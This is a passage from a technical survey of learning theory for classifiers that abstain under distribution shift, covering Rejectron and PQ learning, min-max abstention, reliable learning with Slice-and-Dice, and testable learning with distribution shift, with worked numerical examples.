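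The larger class is necessary because a dense cluster of test inputs may lie so close to the training inputs that no single half-space separates the two. Two half-spaces can still isolate the cluster if they agree on all the training inputs and disagree on the cluster.

### Experiments with letters and digits

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified URejectron on EMNIST, a public collection of handwritten characters. They trained on 7,000 lower-case images of each of the letters a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t, or 56,000 in all. They held back another 3,000 images of each letter and built two test sets of 48,000 images, with the held-back images making up half of each.

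Goldwasser and colleagues built the other half of the adversarial test set from their trained classifier's mistakes. For each letter, they took the first held-back image that the classifier misread and made 3,000 copies of it, changing a single pixel in each by at most 4 on a scale of 256. The other half of the natural test set consisted of capital versions of the same eight letters.

For the simplified algorithm, which had only one round, Goldwasser and colleagues trained one model to recognize the letters and another to tell training images from test images. They rejected the images that the second model scored as most typical of the test set. They tried this with random forests, which combine many decision trees, and with small neural networks. The random forest misclassified 3.6% of ordinary letters, and the neural network 1.3%. They varied the rejection threshold and plotted the rejection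 rate on P against the error rate among the accepted test images. They report that a suitable threshold kept both rates low.

They also trained SelectiveNet, which does not use the test inputs, and set it to answer about 70% of inputs. It gave these results:

| Test images | Rejected | Wrong among the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lower-case letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Natural test set, with capitals | 45.89% | 0.81% |
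| Adversarial test set, with repeated mistakes | 24.04% | 76.78% |

SelectiveNet did well on the natural test set, where most of its rejections were capitals. It failed on the repeated mistakes, even though it rejected about a fifth of the ordinary letters.

The 76.78% error rate presumably refers to the near copies alone, because it is too high for the whole adversarial test set. Half of that set consists of ordinary letters, on which SelectiveNet makes almost no errors. Even if it rejected 24.04% of the set and misclassified every near copy, errors would make up at most 66% of its answers.

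Montasser adds an experiment on telling even handwritten digits from odd ones. The training images show only the digits 0 to 5, while half of the test images show 6 to 9. He trained the second model on one sample of test digits and measured the results on another. The one-round URejectron achieved a better trade-off between rejections on P and errors on Q than SelectiveNet, which he ran at ten settings.

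One conference reviewer of the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues found the letter experiment inadequate. The reviewer argued that training a model to tell test images from training images is the naive approach and should have been the baseline for testing the full algorithm. Thousands of near copies of a few images are also very easy to detect. The reviewer suggested a harder test set made by blending pairs of misread images. Goldwasser and colleagues left a full evaluation to future work, and the reviewer kept the original score.

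The criticism seems fair. The letters illustrate how much a learner gains from seeing the test inputs, but they provide little evidence about Rejectron itself. The theorems don't help much with these models either. With about 56,000 inputs and ε = 10%, the bound on rejections is below 100% only if the VC dimension d is below about 170, and d is almost certainly much larger for these forests and networks.

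The same reviewer doubted that a developer would collect test inputs and leave them unlabelled, and thought it unethical to do so just to save money on labelling. This is a good objection for a face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned faces, a case where Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning. It has less force when an attacker chooses the test inputs, because the unlabelled inputs are then the ones the system has to classify anyway, and the developer doesn't need to suspect a shift or collect anything. Another reviewer worried that the classifier might reject a large part of Q, which the bounds in the previous section rule out only when Q resembles P.

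Ginsberg and colleagues later built a multi-round version for neural networks and decision trees. They consider the lack of any control on overfitting the most serious obstacle to using Rejectron in practice. A flexible network can fit all the training labels and still assign almost any labels to the test inputs. Step 2 could then find a c that disagrees with h on most test inputs, including ordinary ones, and Rejectron would reject them.

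Ginsberg and colleagues therefore also train classifiers to disagree with h on fresh ordinary inputs and compare the two disagreement rates. If the rate is clearly higher on the test inputs, they conclude that the distribution has shifted in a way that may harm h. Their method outperformed earlier ones, particularly with as few as ten test inputs. But it flags the test set as a whole and doesn't identify which inputs to reject, so it is not the evaluation the reviewer asked for.

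*Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies Rejectron to programs that imitate an expert through a sequence of steps. The learner runs the algorithm separately for each step, and the program stops at the first situation that Rejectron rejects. If γ is the permitted rate of errors or rejections at each step, the number of examples needed grows as 1/γ², as the √(d/n) rate would suggest.

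## Charging a fixed price for each abstention

PQ learning limits errors on the test distribution Q and abstentions on the training distribution P separately. Kalai and Kanade instead have the learner try to keep a single total loss low on the test inputs. Each error adds 1 to this total and each abstention adds a fixed amount α, as in Chow's original model. If a human review costs $2 and a wrong answer costs $20, then α = 0.1. Tossing a coin between two labels gives an average loss of 1/2, so most work with a fixed α assumes that it is below 1/2, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019).

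As before, the learner trains h on n labelled inputs from P, without training errors, and then receives n unlabelled test inputs x₁, …, xₙ. For each xᵢ, it chooses a probability aᵢ of abstaining. If the target function is f, its average loss is

loss(f, a) = (1/n) · Σ [ α·aᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)·|f(xᵢ) − h(xᵢ)| ],

where |f(xᵢ) − h(xᵢ)| is 1 if h errs on xᵢ and 0 otherwise.

### Min-max abstention

The learner doesn't know f, so it can't compute this loss. But it does know that f is in the version space V. For any choice of a, it can therefore ask how large the loss would be if the target were the least favourable classifier in V. Min-max abstention chooses the probabilities that make this worst loss as small as possible:

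min over a of ( max over g in V of loss(g, a) ).

This problem depends only on V, which the training data determines, and on h and the test inputs, which the learner already has. It doesn't involve P, Q or f. Since f is in V, the actual loss is at most the worst loss the learner computed.

In the interval run from the previous section, h predicts 0 everywhere and an adversary has put 300 of the 1,000 test inputs into one gap. Suppose ten other gaps hold ten test inputs each, the rest hold fewer, and α = 0.1. Any interval in V fits inside a single gap, so if the learner answers every input with h, in the worst case it is wrong on all 300 in the fullest gap.

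Each abstention in the packed gap adds 0.1 to the loss and removes one possible error. Abstaining there therefore lowers the worst-case loss until the learner expects to answer only ten of the packed inputs. The ten next-fullest gaps also hold ten inputs each, so reducing the worst case by one more error would take one abstention in each of eleven gaps, adding 1.1 to the loss. The learner therefore abstains on each packed input with probability 29/30 and answers all the others. The abstentions add 29 to the loss and the worst case adds ten errors, for a total of 39 out of 1,000, or 3.9%.

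If the adversary put only 100 inputs in the gap, few enough for Rejectron to accept them all, the min-max learner would still abstain on each with probability 90%. Its worst-case loss would be 1.9%.

### Solving the problem with ERM

For any single g, the loss is a linear function of the probabilities a. The worst loss is the largest of these linear functions, so it is convex, and any local minimum is also a global minimum. Standard methods can therefore minimize the worst loss if the learner can find the worst g for any a.

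Kalai and Kanade use the ellipsoid algorithm, which keeps a region known to contain a solution and repeatedly cuts part of it away. In each step, the learner tries some a and finds the worst g for it. To improve a, the learner should abstain more where this g disagrees with h and less where they agree. After a number of steps polynomial in n, the worst loss is within 1/n of the minimum.

A subroutine called FLIP finds the worst g with one call to ERM, using the same trick as Rejectron. It builds an artificial dataset with

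- 4n² copies of each training input, with its correct label;
- 3n(1 − aᵢ) copies of each test input xᵢ, rounded down, with the label 1 − h(xᵢ).

As before, a single training input outweighs all the test inputs together, so ERM returns a classifier in V. It picks one that disagrees most with h on the test inputs, weighting each input by the learner's probability of answering it. Rounding changes the loss by at most 1/(3n).

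With n = 100,000, the dataset would have about 4 × 10¹⁵ rows. If the ERM procedure accepts weights, 2n rows are enough. Weights would also let a developer penalize missing an illegal image more than wrongly blocking a legal one. Because h is fixed, it can make only one kind of error on each test input, so the developer can weight the input by the penalty for that error.

Min-max abstention doesn't change the classifier h, so it can be added to one already in use. Choosing h and the abstentions together would improve the guarantee by only a constant factor.

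### The guarantees

In the transductive version, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training inputs and the real test inputs, every test set that the adversary could submit satisfies

loss ≤ α · (fraction of inputs altered) + (1/n) · [ 2d · log(2n) + log(1/δ) ],

with logarithms to base 2.

A learner that knew which inputs the adversary had altered could abstain on exactly those. It would incur a loss of α for each abstention and could make errors only on unaltered inputs. The min-max learner lacks this knowledge, but it minimizes the worst loss over all possible choices, including abstaining on exactly the altered inputs. Its worst loss is therefore no higher than the informed learner's, apart from a small optimization error.

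The splitting argument used for Rejectron limits the errors on unaltered inputs. Here it only has to cover pairs of classifiers, and there are fewer than (2n)^(2d) distinct pairs on the 2n inputs, which gives the term 2d · log(2n).

For example, let d = 10, n = 100,000, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, and suppose the adversary alters 5% of the inputs. The altered inputs contribute 0.5% to the bound and the other term contributes 0.36%, so the loss is at most about 0.86%. Under the same conditions, the best bound from Rejectron's theorem is 4.3%, when ε is about 1.9%.

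When the test inputs come from a distribution Q, Kalai and Kanade prove that the expected loss is at most

α · TV(P, Q) + 2d · log(3n)/n.

If P and Q are the same, only the second term remains, and the guarantee has the d/n rate of ordinary learning. The same bound holds for a fresh input from Q. The learner replaces one of the test inputs with the fresh one and solves the whole problem again, which would take a lot of computation for a system that receives inputs one at a time.

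### What happens to the √(d/n) lower bound

Rejectron's bound on rejections must cover regions built from up to 2/ε classifiers, whereas the argument above needs only pairs. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no PQ learner can improve on √(d/n) in general, so a better algorithm can't fully explain the difference, and the change in what is penalized also matters.

In the hard case behind that result, with d = 10 and n = 100,000, ten of the 2,828 numbers that Q covers have label 1. With a fixed price of α = 0.1, the learner can predict 0 on all the numbers it hasn't seen and lose at most 0.35%. This loss is still of order √(d/n), but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because the total variation distance is 0.996 and the bound is above 10%. Kalai and Kanade have reduced the excess over α · TV(P, Q) to about d/n, but the total loss can be larger than d/n.

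They call their guarantee stronger because it implies a PQ guarantee with the best possible rate, while the reverse conversion gives a worse rate. A PQ learner rejects at most a fraction rej(P) + TV(P, Q) of the inputs from Q, so its loss is at most α · TV(P, Q) plus a term of order √(d/n), rather than d/n.

To get a PQ guarantee from a fixed price, the learner builds a test set in which a share λ of the inputs comes from Q and the rest from P. It sets the price α to λ/(1 − λ), so that err(Q) and rej(P) both have weight λ in the loss on this mixture. Their sum is therefore at most 1/λ times that loss. Because the mixture is within total variation distance λ of P, the expected sum is at most α plus a term of order d/(nλ), up to a logarithmic factor. With λ = √(d/n), both terms are of order √(d/n), up to that factor.

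The constants are less impressive. With d = 10, n = 100,000 and half of the inputs from P used to make up the test set, setting λ = √(d/n) = 1% gives an upper bound of about 70% on the expected sum. Setting λ = 8% lowers the bound to about 17%. Rejectron's theorem gives 29.8%, but this bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ rather than on average. Kalai and Kanade suggest using Markov's inequality to get a high-probability bound, but for a probability of 95% this multiplies the bound on the expected sum by 20, which makes it useless here.

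Their bound for a distribution Q also has to be on the expected loss. Suppose P always produces the input 1, Q produces 1 or 2 with equal probability, and 2 could have either label. The learner can do no better than abstain on every 2, with a loss of α each time. The number of 2s varies by about √n from one test set to another, so there is a constant probability that the loss exceeds α · TV(P, Q) by at least α/√n. With α = 0.1 and n = 100,000, α/√n is only 0.03%, but for large enough n it is more than d/n. The transductive theorem can hold with high probability because its bound depends on the number of inputs actually altered.

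### A better measure of the shift

Total variation distance can exaggerate how much the learner needs to abstain. If P is uniform between 0 and 1 and Q is uniform between 0 and 1/2, the distance is 1/2, although no test input comes from an unfamiliar region. Any classifier's error rate on Q is at most twice its error rate on P, so answering everything may be cheaper than abstaining on half the inputs. Kalai and Kanade therefore define, for any k ≥ 1,

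D_k(P‖Q) = Σ max( Q(x) − k·P(x), 0 ),

which counts only the part of Q that exceeds k times P. D₁ is the total variation distance. They prove that the expected loss is at most α · D_k(P‖Q) + 2dk · log(3n)/n for every k, so the best k gives the bound. The learner doesn't need to know this k, since the algorithm stays the same.

In the uniform example, D₂ = 0. With the same d, n and α as before, the bound falls from 5.4% to 0.73%. For the mushroom classifier in the second section, D₁₀ includes only the new species, which makes up 10% of Q, and the bound falls from 9.5% to 4.6%. If Q(x) is never more than k times P(x), then D_k = 0 and the bound is k times the one for ordinary learning, as it is under the usual assumption of a bounded shift.

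### Linear regression

Kalai and Kanade also apply min-max abstention to linear regression, where the learner predicts a number between −1 and 1. Inputs are vectors of length at most 1, and the average label of an input x is w·x for an unknown vector w, also of length at most 1. The loss of an answer is its squared distance from this average, so abstaining at α = 0.01 incurs the same loss as being off by 0.1. Because individual labels are noisy, V now contains every linear function whose predictions on the training inputs are close enough to those of h. FLIP no longer works, since a real-valued prediction has no opposite label. The learner must instead maximize a quadratic function under two quadratic constraints. This is the Celis–Dennis–Tapia problem, which can be solved in polynomial time. The method therefore runs in polynomial time without assuming an ERM procedure, which for many classes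 of classifiers would have to solve an NP-hard problem. The expected loss is at most α · TV(P, Q) plus a constant times log(n)/√n.

Label noise doesn't by itself make this learner abstain. *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing* (2023) also uses a fixed price, but its method tests whether the noise variance at an input is too high relative to that price.

### Choosing between a price and a limit

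If the distribution is known and doesn't change, it matters little whether a developer sets a price for each abstention or a limit on errors or abstentions. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three goals: minimizing total loss when each abstention has a fixed price, answering as many inputs as possible at a given error rate, and minimizing the error rate for a given share of answers. All three lead to a rule that abstains when the expected loss from answering exceeds a threshold. For the first goal, the threshold is the price. *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift* (2018) points out that a developer who can solve the problem for any given share of abstentions can also solve it for a price, by trying different shares.

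This equivalence doesn't carry over to PQ learning, which counts errors on Q but rejections on P. A fixed price is better when the developer knows what a review and an error cost and wants the lowest total, while PQ learning is better when there is a hard limit on how many ordinary inputs the system may reject. In the example with 5% altered inputs, a loss of 0.86% could come entirely from abstaining on 8,565 ordinary inputs out of 100,000 inputs in total, so a platform that has promised to reject at most 1% of ordinary messages can't rely on such a bound.

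A price can also be hard to set. Franc and colleagues mention cases where errors and rejections are measured in different units, as when a hospital has to weigh a missed tumour against an hour of a radiologist's time. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* recommends limiting the share of rejections when the bottleneck is how fast people can process them. But neither formulation here sets a fixed limit on total rejections, because both allow more rejections as the adversary alters more inputs. A later section covers actual review costs and prices that rise with the workload.

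PQ learning also has more follow-up work. Kalai and Kanade left open how to extend their model to streams and to the agnostic case, in which C may contain no perfect classifier. Chandrasekaran and colleagues treat the agnostic case for PQ learning, and *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) describes its model of streams as an online version of PQ learning.

The table shows how α affects the transductive guarantee, with d = 10, n = 100,000, δ = 0.05 and 5% of inputs altered. The last two columns give the most errors and the most abstentions that the bound allows, but the two maximums can't occur together.

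| Price α | Bound on loss | Most errors | Most abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.41% | 406 | 40,651 |
| 0.1 | 0.86% | 856 | 8,565 |
| 0.5 | 2.86% | 2,856 | 5,713 |

If a developer sets α too low, the learner may send people far more inputs than they can review. For example, if the true price is 0.1 but the developer uses 0.01, the bound allows 40,651 abstentions, whose true cost would be 4.1% instead of 0.86%. If α is below about 0.0038, the bound is higher than the cost of abstaining on every input, so it is useless. As α approaches zero, the learner abstains wherever any classifier in V disagrees with h, much like Rivest and Sloan's learner.

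If α is too high, the learner risks errors that a review would have avoided. At α = 0.5, up to 57% of the 5,000 altered inputs could get a wrong answer, compared with 17% at α = 0.1. Once α reaches 1, the penalty for abstaining is at least as large as the penalty for an error, so the learner has no reason to abstain, and an adversary can again repeat a single mistake thousands of times.

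## Making it computable with learners that err on one side only

Rejectron and min-max abstention both decide where to abstain by calling ERM on an artificial dataset, in which each test input is labeled with the opposite of h's prediction. Linear programming can quickly find a half-space that fits all the labels if one exists. But often no half-space fits all the labels in an artificial dataset, and finding the one with the fewest errors is much harder. Klivans and colleagues point out that ERM is NP-hard even for very simple classes, so most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm for it exists. Rejectron needs ERM even if the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian.

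In their Slice-and-Dice algorithm, Kalai and Kanade replace ERM with a reliable learner, which has to handle noise in only one of the two labels. They also prove the converse, that one can build a reliable learner from any PQ learner.

### Reliable learning

Kalai, Kanade and Mansour, in *Reliable Agnostic Learning*, give the example of a spam filter, where losing an important message is much worse than letting some spam through. In their model there is no separate test distribution. Inputs x and labels y come from a single distribution, and the labels may be noisy in any way. A classifier h has two error rates:

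- false⁺(h) = Pr[ h(x) = 1 and y = 0 ], the rate of false positives;
- false⁻(h) = Pr[ h(x) = 0 and y = 1 ], the rate of false negatives.

Consider all the classifiers in C that have no false positives, and let opt⁺ be the lowest false-negative rate among them. A positive reliable learner returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier h with

false⁺(h) ≤ ε and false⁻(h) ≤ opt⁺ + ε.

A negative reliable learner does the same with the two kinds of error swapped, and a class is reliably learnable if it has both kinds of learner. C must contain the constant classifiers 0 and 1, so that there is always a classifier to compare h with.

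Suppose a filter counts the suspicious words in each message and flags messages with at least k of them. We choose k using these 1,000 messages:

| Suspicious words | Ordinary messages | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 20 |
| One | 40 | 60 |
| Two or more | 0 | 180 |

ERM chooses k = 1, which gives 60 errors, 40 of them false positives. The best rule without false positives is k = 2, which misses 80 spam messages, so opt⁺ is 8%. With ε = 1%, a positive reliable learner may flag at most 10 ordinary messages and miss at most 90 spam messages.

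This task is no harder than agnostic learning, in which the learner must come within ε of the lowest total error in C. Kalai and colleagues prove this by relabelling the data. They change each label 1 to 0 with probability 1/2 − ε/4 and leave the 0s alone. On the relabelled data, the expected error rate of any classifier h is

false⁺(h) + (ε/2) · false⁻(h) + a constant that does not depend on h,

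where both rates refer to the original labels. With ε = 1%, one false positive counts as much as 200 false negatives. An agnostic learner that comes within ε²/2 of the lowest error on the relabelled data is therefore a positive reliable learner on the original data.

Learning with one-sided error may also be much easier. If some classifier in C has no false positives, it predicts 0 on every input labeled 0, so the learner can rely on the 0 labels and only the 1 labels are noisy.

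### The algorithm

Slice-and-Dice first trains an ordinary classifier c on the labelled training inputs. The final selective classifier either agrees with c or abstains. To decide where to abstain, the algorithm splits the inputs into two slices, those on which c predicts 0 and those on which it predicts 1. It handles the first slice as follows.

1. If the slice contains less than a fraction ε of P, reject all of it.
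2. If the test inputs that remain in the slice make up at most a fraction ε of Q, stop.
3. Mix equal numbers of training inputs from the slice, with their true labels, and remaining test inputs from the slice, all with label 1.
4. Run the positive reliable learner on this mixture to get a classifier c′. If c′ gives label 1 to less than a fraction ε/2 of the remaining test inputs, stop.
5. Otherwise, reject every input in the slice to which c′ gives label 1, and go back to step 2.

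In the slice where c predicts 1, the algorithm labels the test inputs 0, uses the negative reliable learner, and rejects the inputs that c′ labels 0.

Each pass through step 5 removes at least a fraction ε/2 of the test inputs that remain in the slice. After (2/ε) · ln(1/ε) passes, at most a fraction ε of Q can be left, so the algorithm stops. For ε = 1%, this is about 920 passes per slice.

In the earlier run on intervals, with ε = 0.1, c predicts 0 everywhere, so all the inputs are in one slice. The reliable learner returns an interval around the 300 packed test inputs, and the algorithm rejects it. In the next round, the best interval contains only ten of the remaining 700 test inputs. This is below the 5% threshold, so the algorithm stops, having rejected the same cluster as Rejectron.

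### Why the algorithm splits the inputs

Without the split, the algorithm would have to find a classifier in C that separates the unfamiliar test inputs from the training inputs, and C may not contain one. Kalai and Kanade show this with half-spaces in the plane whose boundary passes through the origin. P is uniform on two opposite points, u and −u, and Q is uniform on these two and another opposite pair, v and −v. Take u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), and suppose u has label 1 and −u has label 0.

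These labels don't determine the label of v, so a PQ learner must abstain on v and −v. It must also answer on u and −u, which make up all of P. But any half-space whose boundary passes through the origin and avoids these points contains exactly one of u and −u, so rejecting such a half-space would reject half of all ordinary inputs.

Suppose c predicts 1 where x₁ + x₂ > 0. The slice where c predicts 0 contains only −u and −v, and the half-space x₁ − x₂ > 0 contains −v but not −u. In this slice, the training inputs contribute −u with label 0 to the mixture, and the test inputs contribute −u and −v with label 1. A positive reliable learner must avoid false positives, so it marks −v but not −u. In the other slice, the same half-space contains u but not v, so the negative reliable learner can mark v.

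The rejected points are those on which c and the second half-space disagree. Rejectron would reject the same points, but it needs ERM to find such a half-space. URejectron needs a larger class for such cases, whereas Slice-and-Dice searches only C.

### Why errors and rejections stay small

In the slice where c predicts 0, an error is an accepted test input whose correct label is 1. The target f has no false positives on the mixture, because the training inputs have their correct labels and the test inputs are all labeled 1. The reliable learner must therefore have nearly as few false negatives as f, so c′ assigns 1 to nearly as many test inputs as f does. When the algorithm stops at step 4, c′ assigns 1 to less than a fraction ε/2 of the remaining test inputs, so f assigns 1 to less than a fraction ε. If it stops at step 2, too few test inputs remain for errors to exceed ε.

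The argument needs the true labels of the training inputs. If we gave them all label 0, f would have a false positive on every training input in the slice that c misclassifies, and the learner would no longer have to do as well as f.

To limit rejections on P, Kalai and Kanade run the reliable learner with a much smaller error tolerance, ε/(2M), where M is the maximum number of rounds. Since half of the mixture comes from P, the inputs that c gets right but a given round rejects make up at most a fraction ε/M of P, and at most ε over all the rounds. The algorithm may also reject inputs from P that c gets wrong, but there are few of these.

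The other slice works in the same way. If c has an error rate of at most ε/4 on P and we run the algorithm in each slice with ε/4 in place of ε, then err(Q) is at most ε/2 and rej(P) is at most 3ε/4.

Slice-and-Dice runs in polynomial time if the reliable learner does, but it can need a lot of data. With ε = 1% in a single slice, the reliable learner's error must be at most about 0.0005%. For a class with d = 10, the formula of Blumer and colleagues gives about 310 million examples to reach that error, even without noise, compared with 4.6 million training inputs under Rejectron's transductive bound. The theorem covers only the PQ version of the guarantee, not the transductive one.

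### Building a reliable learner from a PQ learner

For the converse, suppose we have a PQ learner and want a positive reliable learner for the spam data. We give the PQ learner the ordinary messages as training inputs, all labelled 0, and the spam as unlabelled test inputs. Let c* be the best rule without false positives, which flags messages with two or more suspicious words. Since c* labels every ordinary message 0, the training data is the same as if c* were the target, so the PQ learner's guarantee holds with c* in place of f.

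The PQ learner returns a selective classifier. We flag a message if this classifier predicts 1 or abstains.

- We flag an ordinary message only if the selective classifier rejects it or wrongly predicts 1. Both are rare on P, provided that we mix ordinary messages into the test sample, as in the second section, to limit errors on P as well.
- We miss a spam message only if the selective classifier predicts 0. Either c* misses it too, which accounts for opt⁺, or the selective classifier disagrees with c*, which is rare on Q.

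The PQ learner may abstain on nearly all the spam, but here abstaining works as well as recognizing it. Swapping the labels gives a negative reliable learner. PQ learning and reliable learning are therefore equivalent, up to polynomial factors in running time and in the number of examples.

### Between noiseless and agnostic learning

When C contains the target and the labels are clean, opt⁺ is 0 and a reliable learner makes few errors of either kind. So reliable learning, and with it PQ learning, is at least as hard as noiseless learning. By the relabelling argument, both are at most as hard as agnostic learning. These comparisons are proved. PQ learning is also strictly harder than noiseless learning for some classes and strictly easier than agnostic learning for others, but only under assumptions about which problems are hard. If NP-hard problems had efficient algorithms, ERM would be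 efficient for all the classes below and these differences would disappear.

Parities are the main evidence that PQ learning is easier than agnostic learning. A parity function picks some of the d bits of an input and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Suppose the training data for a three-bit parity consists of 011 with label 1 and 110 with label 0. If we add two inputs bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, their labels add in the same way. So 101, the sum of the two training inputs, must have label 1, and 000, the sum of any input with itself, must have label 0. These four inputs form the span of the training data. Two parities fit the data, the third bit alone and the sum of the first two bits. They disagree on the other four inputs, 100, 010, 001 and 111.

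For parities, the PQ learner of Kalai and Kanade answers on inputs in the span of the training inputs and abstains elsewhere. It makes no errors for any Q and does not need to see the test inputs in advance. Rivest and Sloan's learner would give the same answers and is practical for parities. Among n + 1 inputs from P, at most d lie outside the span of the others, because such inputs are linearly independent. The expected rejection rate on P is therefore at most d/(n + 1), or about 1% for d = 100 bits and n = 10,000 training inputs.

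This method fails if labels of either kind may be wrong, because a single wrong label can make every answer derived from it wrong. *On Agnostic Boosting and Parity Learning* (Kalai, Mansour and Verbin, 2008) gives an algorithm that learns parities with arbitrary noise in 2^O(d/log d) time, and several cryptographic systems rely on the assumption that no efficient algorithm exists even for random noise. With one-sided noise, where only the 1s may be wrong, a positive reliable learner can ignore the 1s. It predicts 0 on the span of the training inputs labeled 0 and predicts 1 everywhere else.

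Conjunctions provide evidence that PQ learning is harder than noiseless learning. A conjunction outputs 1 if all of its conditions hold, such as a message containing both "bank" and "million". A learner with clean labels can easily learn a conjunction by keeping every condition that holds for all the inputs with label 1. A DNF formula outputs 1 if at least one of several conjunctions does. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a filter that flags messages that contain all of "Nigeria", "bank", "transaction" and "million", or that contain "Viagra" but not "COLT", the name of a learning-theory conference. Valiant asked in 1984 whether DNF formulas can be learned efficiently, and the question is still open even for clean labels.

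A PQ learner for conjunctions would make it possible to learn DNF formulas. Suppose a DNF formula with ten conjunctions labels the data, and half of the labels are 1. None of the conjunctions has false positives, and at least one covers a tenth or more of the inputs with label 1. A positive reliable learner for conjunctions would return a classifier that covers about a tenth of these inputs with almost no false positives. This classifier is right about 55% of the time, slightly better than guessing. Boosting, a standard method for combining many slightly accurate classifiers into a very accurate one, would then learn the formula.

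Half-spaces are at least as hard, because every conjunction is also a half-space. For example, three bits are all 1 exactly when their sum is at least 3. So Slice-and-Dice does not provide an efficient PQ learner for half-spaces under arbitrary P and Q, and any such learner would also solve the DNF problem. Klivans and colleagues show that this obstacle remains even if the learner may refuse whole test sets, but disappears if it may ask for the labels of inputs it chooses.

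One side can be much harder than the other. For conjunctions, negative reliable learning is easy because the rule for clean labels still works, so all the difficulty is in positive reliable learning. A developer who needs to limit only false positives on Q can therefore apply Slice-and-Dice just to the slice where c predicts 1, which is efficient for conjunctions. This would suit a filter that deletes whatever it flags, but its predictions of 0 would have no guarantee. Kanade and Thaler (2014), in *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning*, give an efficient positive reliable learner for disjunctions, which output 1 if at least one condition holds. They also learn majority votes over d bits reliably on both sides in roughly 2^√d time, whereas every known agnostic learner takes at least exponential time in d.

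Reliable learning can also be easier when the distribution of the inputs is known. For Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, the best agnostic learners for half-spaces take d^O(1/ε²) time, and there is strong evidence that this is necessary. *Reliable Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (Diakonikolas, Ren and Zarifis, 2024) gives a reliable learner that reduces the exponent of d to order log(1/ε) or less.

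This does not automatically make PQ learning faster for Gaussian training inputs, because the mixtures in Slice-and-Dice contain test inputs, which need not be Gaussian. The reliable learner therefore has to work for arbitrary inputs. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that give an input label 1 when it lies in all of k half-spaces. For Gaussian inputs, the paper's negative reliable learner has an exponent of order log(k/ε). The paper also proves that statistical-query algorithms, which use only estimated averages over the data, need an exponent of order 1/ε² for PQ learning, even when k = 2 and the training inputs are Gaussian. This lower bound does not rule out faster algorithms of other kinds.

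### Reliable learners in practice

Developers can approximate a positive reliable learner with an ordinary classifier. Kalai and Kanade suggest giving inputs labeled 0 much more weight, discarding some inputs labeled 1, using an algorithm that accepts a separate penalty for each kind of error, or predicting 1 only where the classifier is most confident. In the spam example, giving each ordinary message more than 1.5 times the weight of a spam message is enough to make ERM choose k = 2.

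The theorem does not cover these substitutes. It assumes that in every round the learner comes within ε/(2M) of the best classifier in C without false positives. Weighting does not ensure this, because the training procedure may fail to find the best classifier for the weighted data. Kalai and colleagues note that no efficient way is known to find the best half-space for general costs. Kalai and Kanade expect Slice-and-Dice to be easy to implement with standard classifiers, but they report no experiments.

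If a substitute marks too many ordinary inputs, the developer will notice a high rejection rate on held-out inputs from P. But if the substitute misses a region with many errors, step 4 may stop the algorithm in the first round and accept the whole slice, just as it would if the test inputs were ordinary.

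## Refusing a whole test set, and fast learners for known training distributions

Slice-and-Dice needs a reliable learner that works for arbitrary inputs, and nobody has an efficient one for half-spaces. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) gets around this with a method that weakens the goal and adds an assumption. The learner may refuse a whole test set instead of rejecting single inputs, and the training inputs must follow a known distribution P, such as a Gaussian. The test distribution Q can still be anything.

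### One decision for the whole test set

A TDS learner (for "testable learning with distribution shift") receives labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, like a PQ learner. It then either refuses the test set or accepts it and returns a classifier h, which has to answer every input. The definition has two conditions:

- Soundness: with probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, h errs on at most a fraction ε of Q.
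- Completeness: if Q and P are the same, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose a batch of 10,000 inputs contains 9,700 ordinary ones and 300 strange ones, and ε = 1%. A PQ learner may reject all the strange inputs and up to about 97 ordinary ones, and it answers the rest. A TDS learner must accept or refuse the whole batch. If it accepts, at most about 100 of its 10,000 answers are wrong, including those on strange inputs. If it refuses, it doesn't answer any of the inputs, including the 9,700 ordinary ones.

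The learner sometimes has to refuse the whole batch. In the earlier example, the ordinary inputs are men who weigh 170 pounds and the strange ones are men who weigh 180. Both labels for 180 fit the training data, and either could be wrong on 3% of the batch. To keep the probability of a bad acceptance below δ for both possible targets, the learner must refuse with probability at least 1 − 2δ. It may also refuse when the strange inputs are harmless, because completeness only covers the case where Q and P are the same.

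### Checking where good classifiers disagree

Testing whether P and Q are the same can take a number of samples exponential in the dimension d. Research on domain adaptation, which studies learners that cannot refuse, instead uses the discrepancy distance. This is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in C, between how often the two disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q. If it is small, a classifier that is accurate on P is also accurate on Q. All known algorithms for computing the discrepancy distance take exponential time, even for half-spaces.

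Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, point out that because the learner has already trained h, it only has to check whether any classifier near h disagrees with h much more often under Q than under P, instead of comparing all pairs of classifiers. The training data must ensure that the target f is one of these nearby classifiers.

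A simple case is half-spaces in the plane whose boundary passes through the origin. Let P be a standard Gaussian, and suppose there is enough training data to determine the angle of the boundary to within 1 degree. The only inputs with uncertain labels then lie in two wedges, each 2 degrees wide, on opposite sides of the origin. An ordinary input falls in them with probability 4/360, or 1.1%. The learner accepts the test set if less than, say, 2% of it lies in the wedges, and refuses otherwise. If all the strange inputs from the 3% example lie in the wedges, the share rises to about 4% and the learner refuses, but it accepts if they all lie elsewhere, even if they look very odd.

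In 100 dimensions, an error of 1 degree would leave about 14% of ordinary inputs uncertain, so the error must be about 14 times smaller to get back to 1%. The learner can still achieve this in polynomial time. Goel and colleagues note that the same region gives a PQ learner, which abstains on the uncertain inputs and answers the rest. This is the learner mentioned earlier that doesn't need to see the test inputs.

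### Checking moments

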